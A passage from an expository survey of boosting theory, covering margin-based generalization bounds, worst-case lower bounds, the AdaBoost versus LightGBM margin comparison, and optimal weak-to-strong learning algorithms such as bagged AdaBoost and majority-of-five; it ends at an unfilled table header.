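Koltchinskii and Panchenko also proved an early limit. They constructed a class of functions for which the bound fails, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, if 1/θ is replaced with anything that grows more slowly as θ shrinks. Their example concerns classes of real-valued functions in general and does not rule out a better bound for votes over a small base class.

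For votes with few small margins, they found a rate between the square-root and linear forms. For any γ between 2(d − 1)/(2d − 1) and 1, if the margin loss at θ is at most 1/(n^(1−γ/2) · θ^γ), then the true error is at most a constant times the same quantity. With d = 2, γ can be as low as 2/3, and the bound shrinks like n^(−0.67). With d = 10, it shrinks only like n^(−0.53), barely faster than the square-root rate. The proof does not give the constant's value, but setting it to 1 worked well in their experiments with AdaBoost and simple base classifiers.

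### The kth margin bound

Write L for the margin loss at θ. Gao and Zhou proved that, with high probability, every vote satisfies

true error ≤ L + O( C · ln n + √( L · C · ln n ) )

for every θ. The name comes from the kth smallest margin on the training set, because choosing θ amounts to choosing how many of the smallest margins to give up on.

Their proof keeps the committee of 1998 but compares its performance on the training set and on new data with a sharper inequality. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, an event that happens half of the time, and rarer events fluctuate less. In a sample of a million, the observed frequency of an event with probability 1/2 typically strays from the truth by 0.0005, and that of an event with probability 1/100 by 0.0001. An empirical Bernstein inequality takes advantage of this. In the version that Gao and Zhou proved, the error term is

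√( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3n),

where V is the variance measured on the sample. When few training examples have small margins, V is close to L. This puts L under the square root and leaves a linear term that remains even when L is zero.

The logarithm remains because Gao and Zhou's proof still replaces the vote with a committee. They use a committee of 8 ln n / θ² voters, about 11,000 in the running example, so that the replacement adds only 2/n to the bound. The union bound over all such committees then multiplies ln|H| by ln n in both terms.

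If every margin exceeds θ, then L = 0 and only C · ln n is left, as in Breiman's bound. If L is a sizeable fraction, the square-root term dominates, as in the 1998 bound. In between, a few examples with small margins loosen the bound only slightly. In the earlier case, where one example in a million has a margin of 0.001 and all others have margins above 0.1, Breiman's bound is vacuous and the 1998 bound adds 0.113. The kth margin bound adds 0.013 with constants set to 1, because L is only one millionth at θ = 0.1.

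Gao and Zhou also proved that their bound, constants included, is never larger than Breiman's when Breiman's conditions hold and the sample has more than a few examples. In the running example with all margins above 0.1, their bound is 0.26 and Breiman's is 0.60. The 1998 bound is 0.15, smaller than both at this sample size.

This answers only part of Breiman's doubt, though they called it a complete answer. Breiman had inferred from his sharper bound that the smallest margin governs generalization. The new bound undoes that inference because it is sharper still and depends on the whole margin distribution. But it does not explain his experiment with 16-leaf trees, where it favors arc-gv just as the older bounds do.

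Gao and Zhou proved another bound that includes the average margin, which Reyzin and Schapire had pointed to, and a term that behaves like the variance of the margins. They also showed that the average alone is not enough by giving three votes with the same average margin but true errors of 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The bound's constants are 18 times larger, so it is vacuous in the running example.

Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011) gave another answer to Breiman in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*. For each fraction q, they find the largest margin θ such that at most a fraction q of the training examples have margins below θ. They compute a bound from each pair of q and θ and keep the smallest. The θ that produces it is the equilibrium margin, or Emargin. Their bound is uniformly sharper than Breiman's and also contains a logarithm of n. In their experiments,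 AdaBoost usually had a larger Emargin and a smaller test error than LP-AdaBoost, a variant that maximizes the smallest margin by linear programming. The bound has no closed form, so it is harder to compute and to compare with the others.

### Where the two bounds cross

The 2002 bound adds √C ≈ 0.030 to the margin loss, whatever the margin loss is. The amount that the kth margin bound adds grows with L. In the running example, with constants set to 1, the amounts are:

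| Margin loss L | Linear term C · ln n | Root term √(L · C · ln n) | Total added by the kth margin bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0127 | 0 | 0.0127 |
| 0.001 | 0.0127 | 0.0036 | 0.0163 |
| 0.01 | 0.0127 | 0.0113 | 0.0240 |
| 0.024 | 0.0127 | 0.0175 | 0.0302 |
| 0.05 | 0.0127 | 0.0252 | 0.0379 |
| 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0357 | 0.0484 |

The square-root terms are equal when L · ln n = 1, which is a margin loss of 1/ln n, or about 0.07. The kth margin bound also has a linear term, so the full bounds cross at a lower margin loss, about 0.024. At a margin loss of 0.05, the kth margin bound adds 0.038 and the 2002 bound adds 0.030. The linear term shrinks faster than the square-root term as n grows, so for very large samples the crossing moves towards 1/ln n.

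The Sauer–Shelah lemma adds a second logarithm to the kth margin bound when the base class is infinite. With d = 10, the bound's linear term is about 0.16, five times the total that the 2002 bound adds to the margin loss. At this sample size, the kth margin bound is therefore larger than the 2002 bound at every margin loss, including zero.

Neither bound is best everywhere, so at least one of them can be improved for some votes. Finding out how much improvement is possible requires proofs that certain improvements are impossible.

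### The first lower bounds

Grønlund and colleagues published the first margin-based lower bounds in 2019, proving two theorems. Ω, the counterpart of O, means "at least some fixed positive constant times".

**Every algorithm fails.** For every θ below 1/40 and every τ up to 0.49, there is a base class H with the following property. Take any n above a constant times ln|H|/θ² and any learning algorithm. There is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/100, some vote over H has a margin loss of at most τ at θ, and yet the classifier that the algorithm returns has

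true error ≥ τ + Ω( C + √(τ · C) ).

**Some bad vote exists.** For the same range of θ and τ, and for n somewhat larger, there are a base class and a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/100, some vote has a margin loss of at most τ at θ and

true error ≥ τ + Ω( C · ln n + √(τ · C) ).

The theorem about algorithms has the stronger conclusion because it covers every possible algorithm, but its expression has no ln n. The theorem about votes matches the linear term of the kth margin bound, including the logarithm. A failure probability of 1/100 is enough for both theorems, because the upper bounds must hold with probability 1 − δ even when δ is smaller than 1/100.

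### Rare points with hidden labels

The constructions need a small base class that can still produce good margins on any labels used in the proof. Grønlund and colleagues use base classifiers that label each point by a coin toss, plus one classifier that always outputs +1. Suppose up to d points have the label −1. For any weighting of the points, either the constant classifier has the small advantage that boosting needs, or a random classifier has it with probability roughly exp(−θ²d). With |H| random classifiers, at least one is very likely to have this advantage as long as θ²d is below about ln|H|. A procedure modeled on AdaBoost then combines the suitable classifiers into a vote with a margin of at least θ on every point.

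A base class of size |H| can therefore fit arbitrary labels with margin θ on about ln|H|/θ² points. In the running example this is 921 points, if we set the constants to 1 and ignore that a margin of 0.1 is outside the range of the theorems. The complexity ratio C is ln|H|/θ² divided by n.

For τ = 0, one distribution that makes every algorithm fail puts nearly all of its probability on a single heavy point and 1/(10n), or one in ten million, on each of 921 others. A coin toss decides the label of each of these rare points. A sample of a million examples then consists almost entirely of copies of the heavy point and includes only about 88 of the rare ones. The sample gives no information about the labels of the other 833 or so, so any algorithm gets half of them wrong on average. Its true error is about 417 in ten million, or 0.00004, which is C divided by 22.

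Without the heavy point, each of the 921 points would appear more than a thousand times, and the learner could memorize their labels. Adding more rare points would raise the error, but the base class could no longer achieve a margin of θ on all of them.

The coin tosses appear only in the proof, since the theorem needs one fixed distribution. Grønlund and colleagues show that at least one in eleven labelings is bad for the given algorithm, while almost all labelings allow a vote with good margins, so some labeling must have both properties. That labeling depends on the algorithm, and another algorithm may do well on the same distribution.

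The term √(τ · C) comes from a separate group of points with noisy labels. Each point has a preferred label that appears slightly more than half of the time, and the learner has to identify it. For τ = 0.05, for example, 921 such points share a tenth of the total probability, and each appears about 109 times in the sample. If the preferred label has a probability of 55%, the expected split is about 60 to 49, but at roughly one point in six the other label appears more often by chance. Even the best classifier errs on nearly half of the examples from this group, which accounts for the margin loss. The extra error comes from the points where the learner picks the wrong label.

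### Where ln n comes from

For the theorem about votes, the proof can choose the vote after seeing the sample. The proof spreads the probability evenly over about n/ln n points and labels them all +1. In the running example, take 3n/ln n, or about 217,000 points (the published proof uses a different multiple). Each point appears 4.6 times on average in a million draws, but about 1% of the points, or 2,170, never appear. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which collecting all N equally likely coupons takes about N · ln N draws because the last few take so long to turn up.

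The base class contains a vote that answers −1 on 921 of the missing points and +1 everywhere else, with a margin of at least θ on every point. This vote has zero margin loss at θ on the training set, but on new data it errs whenever one of the 921 points comes up, which happens 0.42% of the time. This error rate is a third of C · ln n and about a hundred times the error in the construction with the heavy point.

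A learner has no reason to return this vote, because every label is +1 and the constant classifier in the base class makes no mistakes. Any bound that covers every vote with good margins must include the logarithm, but this theorem does not show that the error of a good algorithm must include it. It also leaves open whether AdaBoost ever returns such a vote.

### The logarithm under the square root

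After 2019, the kth margin bound and the lower bound still differed by a factor of √(ln n) in the root term. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, narrowed the difference. For every margin loss τ of at least C · ln n, they proved that some base class and distribution allow a vote with a margin loss of at most τ and

true error ≥ margin loss + Ω( C · ln n + √( τ · C · ln(1/τ) ) ).

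Their vote errs on points that are underrepresented in the sample, not missing from it. For example, with τ = 0.05, the probability is spread evenly over 921/0.05, or about 18,400 points, all labeled +1. Each point appears 54 times in the sample on average, but by chance some appear only 35 or 40 times. The vote misclassifies only the 921 points that appear least often. Its true error is 5%, because these are one twentieth of the points, but its training error is only about 3.6%, because they average 39 appearances. The smaller the fraction of points the proof picks, the further their counts fall below average, which produces the ln(1/τ).

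The formula settles which logarithms a margin bound needs over most of the range:

- If the margin loss is zero or no more than C · ln n, the linear term dominates, and ln n is unavoidable. The kth margin bound is a matching bound.
- If the margin loss shrinks like a power of n, such as 1/√n, then ln(1/τ) is a fixed fraction of ln n. The kth margin bound is again a matching bound, and its root term needs the logarithm too.
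- If the margin loss stays at a fixed value such as 0.2, no logarithm of n is necessary, and the 2002 bound is a matching bound.

A gap remained between the upper and lower bounds for margin losses that shrink more slowly than any power of n, such as 1/ln n. The gap is modest at realistic sample sizes. In the running example with a margin loss of 0.05, the better upper bound adds 0.030 and the lower bound adds 0.024, both with constants set to 1. Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen conjectured that their lower bound is the correct formula and that the upper bounds could be improved to match it. The gap stayed open until 2025.

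### How to read a worst-case lower bound

These theorems rule out a better general guarantee based only on the margin loss, θ, n and the size of the base class, so an improvement would have to use further information about the distribution, the algorithm or the base classifiers.

Despite these theorems, the upper bounds can be inaccurate on a particular data set. In the hard distributions, the label of one point gives no information about the labels of the others, but in real data similar inputs tend to have the same label, so a learner can do much better. A matching lower bound therefore does not help explain the low test error on the 1998 letter images, for which the margin bound was vacuous.

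The hidden constants are another reason for caution. The 921 badly sampled points in the last example assume a constant of 1. In the published proof, the vote gets ln|H| / (16e²⁸θ²) points wrong, and e²⁸ is about 1.4 trillion. For any base class and margin used in practice, this is far less than one point. The proof establishes how the error must scale with n, θ and |H|, but does not estimate its size for a real sample.

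Grønlund and colleagues noted in 2019 that a lower bound may also lead researchers to look for quantities other than margins. The dispute over arc-gv had already suggested tree depth. The 2020 paper reported that the best boosting programs of the day had worse margins than AdaBoost but slightly lower test error, and it proposed another quantity, the size of the base classifiers' predictions.

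## 2020: Gradient boosting does well with small margins

Jerome Friedman introduced gradient boosting in 2001. XGBoost and LightGBM, two of the most popular boosting programs, run it by default instead of AdaBoost. In 2020 Grønlund and colleagues compared LightGBM with AdaBoost on four data sets. LightGBM had smaller margins and lower test error on all four, so the margin bounds of 1998, 2002 and 2013 rank the two algorithms in the wrong order.

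### From votes to numbers

AdaBoost and gradient boosting both build a score F(x) by adding one tree at a time, and both predict the sign of the score. Cortes, Mohri and Storcheus (2019), in *Regularized Gradient Boosting*, treat them as members of one family. Each member has a loss, a formula that is small when F(x) agrees strongly with the correct label y, and each new tree lowers the average loss on the training set. AdaBoost's loss is exp(−yF(x)). Gradient boosting allows other losses, often ln(1 + exp(−yF(x))), and uses a different kind of tree. In its simplest form, a round has three steps:

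1. For every training example, compute how fast the loss falls as the score moves toward the correct label. With the logarithmic loss, this target is y/(1 + exp(yF(x))).
2. Fit a regression tree to the targets by least squares. A regression tree has a number in each leaf instead of a label.
3. Multiply the tree's outputs by a learning rate, such as 0.1, and add them to F.

All scores start at 0, so the first targets are +0.5 and −0.5. Once an example has a score of 4 on the correct side, its target is only 0.018 in magnitude, and the next tree has almost nothing left to fit there. An AdaBoost tree instead outputs +1 or −1 with the same vote weight for every input, including those that earlier trees already got right.

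Margins are defined for voters whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Grønlund and colleagues therefore divide each regression tree's outputs by the largest absolute value among them and multiply the tree's vote weight by that value. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Neither step changes any predictions.

### AdaBoost against LightGBM

For each data set, they used a random half for training and the other half for testing. Both algorithms ran for 200 rounds, with the same number of leaves per tree and at least 20 training examples in each leaf. The results are averages over five runs, or 100 runs for the small Diabetes set:

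| Data set | Examples | Leaves per tree | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 495,141 | 256 | 3.31% | 2.91% | 0.170 | 0.028 |
| Boone | 65,032 | 96 | 5.89% | 5.52% | 0.311 | 0.082 |
| Higgs | 2,000,000 | 512 | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 5 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 0.148 | 0.142 |

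LightGBM made about 1,000 fewer mistakes than AdaBoost on the roughly 250,000 test examples in Forest Cover. This gap of 0.4 percentage points is more than ten times the standard deviation of AdaBoost's test error between runs. The Diabetes result is weak evidence, because the gap is three test examples and the margins are nearly equal.

On Forest Cover, AdaBoost's kth smallest margin was larger than LightGBM's at every k where at least one of the two was not negative, so the averages do not hide a better margin distribution for LightGBM. Tree depth does not reconcile these results with the margin explanation either. Reyzin and Schapire attributed arc-gv's poor results to its deeper trees, but here LightGBM did better with deeper trees. Its trees had an average depth of 13.9 on Forest Cover, compared with 12.4 for AdaBoost's.

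Grønlund and colleagues also repeated the experiment with decision stumps, which all have the same depth. LightGBM again had lower test error on all four data sets, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. AdaBoost's mean margin was about two to three times as large as LightGBM's on three of them and smaller on Diabetes. This is close to the decisive test that Reyzin and Schapire had looked for, and the result counted against the idea that larger margins explain lower test error.

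### The failure is not about logarithms

Margin bounds depend on the margin through 1/θ². With the mean margin as a rough stand-in for θ, this penalty on Forest Cover is 35 for AdaBoost and about 1,280 for LightGBM, 37 times larger, even though LightGBM made fewer mistakes. LightGBM's penalty is 14 times larger on Boone and 17 times larger on Higgs. Grønlund and colleagues plotted 1/θ² on Forest Cover for every possible margin loss, and the penalty was clearly smaller for AdaBoost.

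The other quantities in the complexity ratio, n and ln|H|, are the same for both algorithms if both kinds of tree are counted the same way. The logarithmic factor is also the same, or nearly so. Forest Cover has 247,570 training examples, so ln n is 12.4. Even a bound that included ln n for AdaBoost and omitted it for LightGBM would still favor AdaBoost by a factor of three, so a sharper logarithmic factor cannot correct the ranking.

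The bound is also vacuous for LightGBM on this data set. A binary tree with 256 leaves has about e³⁴⁵ possible shapes, so ln|H| is at least 345 without counting the tests at the nodes. With θ = 0.028, θ²n is 194. The complexity ratio is therefore at least 1.8 even without a logarithmic factor, while the test error is 2.9%.

### Why the margins shrink

Grønlund and colleagues rescaled individual LightGBM trees trained on Forest Cover so that each tree's largest output was 1 in absolute value. Only about one prediction in 5,000 exceeded 0.95, and most were close to zero, so each tree changes the scores of a few examples and barely affects the rest.

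Such trees still add to the total vote weight. Suppose the first tree outputs 1 on an example whose label is +1, and every later tree has the same weight and outputs 0 there. The unscaled score and the prediction never change, but the margin falls from 1 after one round to 1/2 after two and 1/200 after 200, so 1/θ² rises from 1 to 40,000. LightGBM's margins on Forest Cover shrank quickly in this way during training.

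A bound that takes the size of the base classifiers' outputs into account can be tighter for such votes. The lower bounds of 2019 and 2020 do not rule this out, because their constructions use only base classifiers that output +1 or −1.

### The refined bound

Grønlund and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. Write L for the margin loss at θ. With high probability, every vote f satisfies

true error ≤ L + O( N · ln|H| · ln n / n + √( L · N · ln|H| · ln n / n ) ), where N = max( M/θ², 1/θ ).

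This is the kth margin bound with N in place of 1/θ². The new quantity M, the moment, measures how far the trees' outputs are from the final vote:

1. For one training example x, take the squared difference (f(x) − h(x))² for each tree h and average it over the trees, using their vote weights.
2. Raise this average to the power r, where r is half the base-2 logarithm of 16n (about 12 for a million examples).
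3. Average the results over all training examples and take the rth root.

The high power makes M sensitive to a minority of examples. If the average in step 1 is 1 for 1% of a million examples and 0.01 for the rest, M is 0.68. Since outputs lie between −1 and 1, M is at most 4, so the refined bound is at most a constant factor worse than the kth margin bound.

The proof again replaces the vote with a random committee. Even a small random sample represents a population well when the population varies little, so a small committee is enough when voters mostly output values near zero. The committee still needs about 1/θ members, because a smaller one is likely to miss a rare voter with a large output.

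Suppose ten trees have equal weight, and on every training example exactly one outputs the correct label while the other nine output 0. All margins are 0.1, so 1/θ² is 100. The average squared difference is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, so M/θ² is 9, and N is 1/θ = 10. For any θ, the same construction with 1/θ trees replaces 1/θ² with 1/θ. In the running example, the linear term falls from 0.0127 to 0.0013.

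For voters that output only +1 or −1, the average squared difference is exactly 1 minus the square of the margin. AdaBoost's moment is therefore close to 1 unless its margins are large. The measured moments were as follows, and the last four columns combine them with the mean margins from the first table:

| Data set | M, AdaBoost | M, LightGBM | 1/θ², AdaBoost | 1/θ², LightGBM | M/θ², AdaBoost | M/θ², LightGBM |
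|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 0.969 | 0.025 | 35 | 1,280 | 34 | 32 |
| Boone | 0.917 | 0.056 | 10 | 149 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Higgs | 0.990 | 0.029 | 179 | 3,090 | 177 | 89 |
| Diabetes | 0.973 | 0.214 | 46 | 50 | 44 | 11 |

M/θ² is smaller for LightGBM on all four data sets, which matches the test errors. On Forest Cover and Boone, though, it is almost the same for both algorithms, so the other term in N matters. At the mean margin, 1/θ for LightGBM is 36 on Forest Cover and 12 on Boone, which makes N slightly larger for LightGBM than for AdaBoost. Using the moment removes the 37-fold penalty, but this calculation is too rough to rank the algorithms on those two data sets. Grønlund and colleagues computed N across the whole range of margins on Forest Cover and found that LightGBM did slightly better.

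The evidence for the refined bound is that it ranks two algorithms correctly on four data sets, one of which suggested the idea. The bound's value is far above the test error. The committee size in the proof includes a factor of about 350, which makes the linear term on Forest Cover more than 300, even if ln|H| counts only the shapes of the trees. The comparison also uses the same ln|H| for both algorithms, although trees with a free number in each leaf form a larger class than trees with a label in each leaf. The paper calls the result "not final proof" that small outputs are the real or only explanation.

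### Limits on leaf values

A year earlier, Cortes and colleagues had also linked generalization to the numbers in the leaves. They considered regression trees with at most k internal nodes and p input features, and limited the length of the vector of leaf values (the square root of the sum of their squares) to λ. The Rademacher complexity of this class is at most

λ · √( (4k + 2) · log₂(p + 2) · ln(n + 1) / n ).

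For a vote, the bound adds 4/θ times the weighted average of these complexities to the margin loss, plus a smaller term.

A tree with 256 leaves that all output +1 or −1 has λ = 16. If one leaf outputs 1 and the others output almost nothing, λ is close to 1, so the penalty is about one sixteenth as large. Depending on the actual leaf values, this could outweigh LightGBM's sixfold smaller margins on Forest Cover. Grønlund and colleagues object that the bound ignores how many training examples end up in each leaf, whereas LightGBM's large outputs affect very few examples.

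Cortes and colleagues built an algorithm that penalizes this complexity in each round. Its test error was lower than XGBoost's on seven of eight data sets, with differences significant at the 5% level, and higher on the eighth. On a Higgs data set, its error was 28.6%, compared with 29.1% for XGBoost. The comparison supports using the penalty when designing algorithms, but it is weaker evidence that the bound explains generalization, because XGBoost also had a tuned penalty on leaf values and the two programs searched for trees in different ways.

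### Averaging as an alternative to margins

Other researchers explain boosting without margins, and some return to Breiman's view that it works by reducing variance. Mease and Wyner (2008), in *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, tested AdaBoost on pure noise. They drew 5,000 training points in 20 dimensions and gave each one the minority label with probability 20%, regardless of position. The best possible rule therefore always predicts the majority label, with 20% error. AdaBoost with 256-leaf trees fit all the noisy training labels, and its test error at first rose. Later rounds undid this overfitting, and after 1,000 rounds the test error was 20.0%, compared with about 21.2% for a single tree.

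Mease and Wyner also compared stumps with 8-leaf trees on 200 training examples. When 10% of the labels were noise, the trees had the lower test error in 96 of 100 simulations. Without noise, the stumps won in 81. Replies published alongside the paper disagreed about what this meant for margins:

- Freund and Schapire argued that the margin theory can account for the noisy case, because larger trees produce much larger margins, which can outweigh their extra complexity.
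- Kristin Bennett measured the margins in one run of each experiment. The larger trees had the larger margins in both, so in the noise-free case margins did not predict the winner.
- Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani found that the advantage of larger trees disappeared with 2,000 training examples. It also disappeared when they multiplied each tree's contribution by 0.1, and stumps then did best.

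In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015), Wyner, Olson and colleagues used averaging to explain why both methods work well. An interpolating classifier fits every training example, including the mislabeled ones. A deep tree can do this by giving the wrong label to only a thin strip around a mislabeled point. Different trees produce different strips, and a vote among them keeps the wrong label on little more than their overlap. Random forests, a form of bagging with deep trees, are designed to work this way. Wyner and colleagues argue that AdaBoost does too, because its vote splits into a sum of smaller votes that each fit the training data perfectly.

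They ran AdaBoost on 5,000 points in 20 dimensions, with 1,000 points chosen at random to have the minority label. On new points, AdaBoost's vote disagreed with the best possible rule 14.3% of the time after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point also interpolates, but it would disagree about 20% of the time because it does no averaging.

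This account explains why a perfect fit to noisy data need not be harmful, and it covers random forests, which do not minimize any loss for the ensemble as a whole. It explains the 2020 comparison less well. On Forest Cover and Boone, AdaBoost and LightGBM both fit the training data almost perfectly, so interpolation does not distinguish them. On Higgs neither did, with training errors of 17.8% and 18.5%, and LightGBM's lead was largest there. Wyner and colleagues offer their mechanism as a conjecture, and they give no quantity that one could compute from the training data and compare with the test error.

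Their practical advice, which is specific to classification error, is to boost large trees for many rounds without stopping early. In *Comment* (2008), Buja, Mease and Wyner acknowledged that AdaBoost's probability estimates overfit quickly even while its classification error keeps improving. Peter Bühlmann and Torsten Hothorn answered in *Rejoinder* (2008) that not stopping early gained only 1–2% in Mease and Wyner's examples and can do great damage in other applications. Simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) support Bühlmann and Hothorn for squared-error loss. In those simulations, test error had a clear best stopping point, which came later as the sample grew.

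### A broader test in 2025

Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Revisited*, compared nine boosting methods on 20 data sets. Three were AdaBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM. The other six choose all the vote weights together by solving an optimization problem, usually one that involves the margins. One of these, MD-Boost, maximizes the average margin and minimizes the margins' variance. With trees of depth 5, it had the lowest mean accuracy of the nine, at 82.0%, compared with 83.6% for AdaBoost and LightGBM and 83.8% for XGBoost. Most differences on individual data sets were not statistically significant.

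Akkerman and colleagues also plotted the margins on test data for two of the data sets. Neither the smallest margin nor the variance of the margins reliably identified the most accurate method, and they concluded that margin distributions cannot fully explain the differences in performance. Margin bounds use training margins, so this is indirect evidence about the bounds. The analysis also left out the size of individual trees' outputs, so it does not test the refined bound.

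## 2022–2026: Boosting algorithms that avoid AdaBoost's logarithm

The lower bounds of 2019 and 2020 left open whether AdaBoost's own error ever includes a logarithmic factor, and whether a better algorithm can avoid it. Between 2022 and 2025, theorists around Kasper Green Larsen at Aarhus University showed that AdaBoost's error does include the factor in the worst case, and that a vote over several AdaBoost runs, each on part of the data, removes it.

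### The best possible error

The setting is weak-to-strong learning, the problem Kearns and Valiant posed. An unknown rule correctly labels every input, without noise. The weak learner has advantage γ and picks its classifiers from a base class of VC dimension d. Given enough examples, a strong learner must reach any chosen error above zero with any chosen probability 1 − δ. AdaBoost is a strong learner, so the remaining question was how small the error can be after n examples.

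Until 2022, the best guarantee for any such algorithm was the one for AdaBoost. AdaBoost fits the training data with about ln n/γ² base classifiers, each of which can label the n points in at most about (n/d)^d ways. If we put the logarithm of the number of combinations of these labelings into the bound for classifiers without training mistakes, we get an error bound of order d · ln(n/d) · ln n / (γ²n), which is 0.16 in the running example.

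Larsen and Ritzert (2022), in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, proved that the best possible error is of order

d/(γ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n.

In the running example this is 0.001, nearly all of it from the first term. They gave an algorithm that attains this rate and a lower bound that holds even for algorithms given the data distribution and the full list of possible labeling rules. The lower bound covers advantages between 2^(−d) and 1/80.

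### A margin bound for a constant error

Their algorithm relies on a margin bound that guarantees only a constant error. There is a constant α such that, given at least α · (d/γ² + ln(1/δ)) examples, with probability 1 − δ every vote whose training margins are all at least γ has a true error of at most 1/200. The bound contains no logarithm of n, d or γ.

This is compatible with the 2019 lower bound, which applies only when n is much larger than d/γ². If the error is ln(x)/x, where x = γ²n/d, it falls to 1/200 when x is about 1,460, whatever d and γ are. The logarithm therefore changes only the constant multiplying d/γ² in the required n. With ln n in place of ln x, the required x would grow with d/γ².

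The proof replaces the vote by a random committee, as in 1998, but uses the committee differently:

1. Draw about 1/γ² voters according to their weights and discard each with probability 1/2. Because the training margins are at least γ, the committee is right on nearly all training examples.
2. On any input, including unseen ones, the committee is unlikely to be close to a tie, even if the original vote is. The random discards spread out its total.
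3. Votes that stay clear of a tie can produce every combination of labels on only a small fraction of the points, once n is a large multiple of d/γ². The committee's error on new data is then close to its error on the training data.
4. The original vote errs at most three times as often as the committee does on average, which gives 1/200.

The multiple of d/γ² in step 3 is about 10⁴¹, even with the proof's one unspecified constant set to 1. The theorem therefore shows how the required sample size scales with d and γ, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful on real data sets.

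### From 1/200 to the optimal rate

Larsen and Ritzert got from a constant error to one that shrinks like 1/n by adapting a subsampling scheme that Steve Hanneke devised in 2016 for ordinary learning without boosting. The algorithm splits the data into four quarters, A₀ to A₃, and makes three recursive calls on A₀, each of which also keeps a different pair of the other quarters in full. Each call splits A₀ again in the same way, until fewer than four examples remain to split. This produces about n^0.79 overlapping subsamples, or 57,000 for a million examples, each with about two thirds of the data. The algorithm then runs a variant of AdaBoost on every subsample and returns the majority vote of the resulting classifiers, each of which is itself a majority vote.

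The overlaps ensure that the runs rarely make the same mistakes. If the combined vote of all runs that left out A₁ has error p, then about p · n/4 of the examples in A₁ fall in the region where it errs, because those examples are new to the vote. Every run in the other two groups trained on all of A₁ and has good margins on these examples. If the region contains at least on the order of d/γ² of them, the margin bound limits such a run's error inside the region to 1/200, so the chance that the run and the vote are both wrong on a new input is at most p/200. If it contains fewer, p is already at most of order d/(γ²n).

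The goal is to prove an error of at most E with n examples. Each group's vote uses a quarter as many examples at the next level of the recursion, so its error p is at most 4E. If the overall majority is wrong, at least one group's vote is wrong. That group supplies only a third of the runs, so at least a quarter of the runs in the other groups must also be wrong. Each run in the other groups errs together with that group's vote at most p/200 of the time, so the probability that the vote and at least a quarter of those runs are wrong is at most 4p/200 for one group and 12p/200 across all three. This is at most 0.24E, which is below E, so the argument repeats at every level without adding a logarithmic factor.

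### Why AdaBoost cannot match this rate

A sharper analysis might still have shown that AdaBoost is optimal on its own. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023), in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*, ruled this out. They constructed a distribution and a weak learner for which, with constant probability, AdaBoost's error is at least a constant times

d · ln(γ²n/d) / (γ²n).

In the running example the logarithm is 6.9. With all constants set to 1, AdaBoost would need about 9 million examples to guarantee an error of 0.001, and an optimal algorithm would need one million.

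The distribution is uniform over a finite list of points, all labeled +1. As in the 2019 proof, the list is just long enough that about d/γ² points never appear in the sample. With 200,000 points in the running example, about 1,350 never appear in a million draws. What is new is that AdaBoost itself builds the bad vote, because of how the weak learner responds to it:

1. AdaBoost's weightings give a positive weight to every training example. Any point with zero weight is therefore missing from the training set, and the weak learner can compute the full list of missing points. It selects a fixed set of about d/γ² of them.
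2. If a weighting concentrates on few points, the weak learner searches a large collection of random classifiers. It returns one that has advantage γ on the weighting but is wrong on a fraction 1/2 + γ of the selected missing points.
3. If a weighting is spread over many points, the weak learner returns a special classifier that answers +1 everywhere except on another d/γ² or so points.

Every returned classifier meets the definition of a weak learner, but AdaBoost cannot combine them without errors. If the special classifier gets more than a small multiple of γ of the total weight, the vote is wrong on many of the points where that classifier outputs −1. If it gets less, it cannot offset the slight bias of the random classifiers, and the vote is wrong on a constant fraction of the selected missing points. For example, if the vote gets 500 of the 200,000 points wrong, its true error is 0.25%.

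The argument covers any algorithm that returns a weighted vote, sets the weights from performance on the training data alone, and gives every training example a positive weight in every call. It also covers several variants of AdaBoost that aim for larger margins. It fails when a run uses only a random part of the data. Most points with zero weight are then in the rest of the training set, and nothing in the weak learner's input shows which ones are missing from the whole set. Its errors are therefore mostly on points that other runs have seen and classify correctly.

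### Bagging, majority of five and majority of three

Larsen and Ritzert's 57,000 subsamples make their algorithm slow. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) showed that ordinary bagging can replace them. About 18 · ln(2n/δ) random resamples are enough, or 316 for a million examples and δ = 0.05, and each can be as small as 2% of the training set. Running AdaBoost on each resample and taking a majority vote reaches the optimal rate with probability 1 − δ.

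Hanneke's argument does not carry over directly, because it needs a third of all runs to have left out the same quarter of the data, and a few dozen random resamples together leave out almost nothing. Larsen instead compared the bagged vote with an imaginary vote over every possible resample. If the imaginary vote has a margin above 1/3 on an input, a bagged vote of a few hundred runs is very likely to be right there too. The proof therefore only has to analyze the imaginary vote, which involves no random choice of resamples.

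*The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen, 2024) simplified the method further. Its algorithm splits the training set into five disjoint pieces, runs AdaBoost on each, and takes the majority vote of the five results. For a given input, let p be the probability that a run on a random piece gets it wrong. The majority errs only if at least three of the five runs do, and because the runs are independent, this happens with probability at most 10p³. The proof then has to bound how many inputs have a large p.

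Take the region of inputs where p is about 1/8. A run has good margins on all the training examples it saw from this region and still errs there one time in eight. The margin bound without a logarithm, √(d/(γ²n)), therefore implies that the run saw at most about 64 · d/γ² examples from the region, so the region's share of the distribution is at most of order 64 · d/(γ²n). In general the share is at most of order 1/p² times d/(γ²n). The table shows what each region then adds to the error, in units of d/(γ²n) and without constants:

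| Runs | Chance that the majority errs | Margin bound in the proof | Share of inputs | Added error | Sum over p = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
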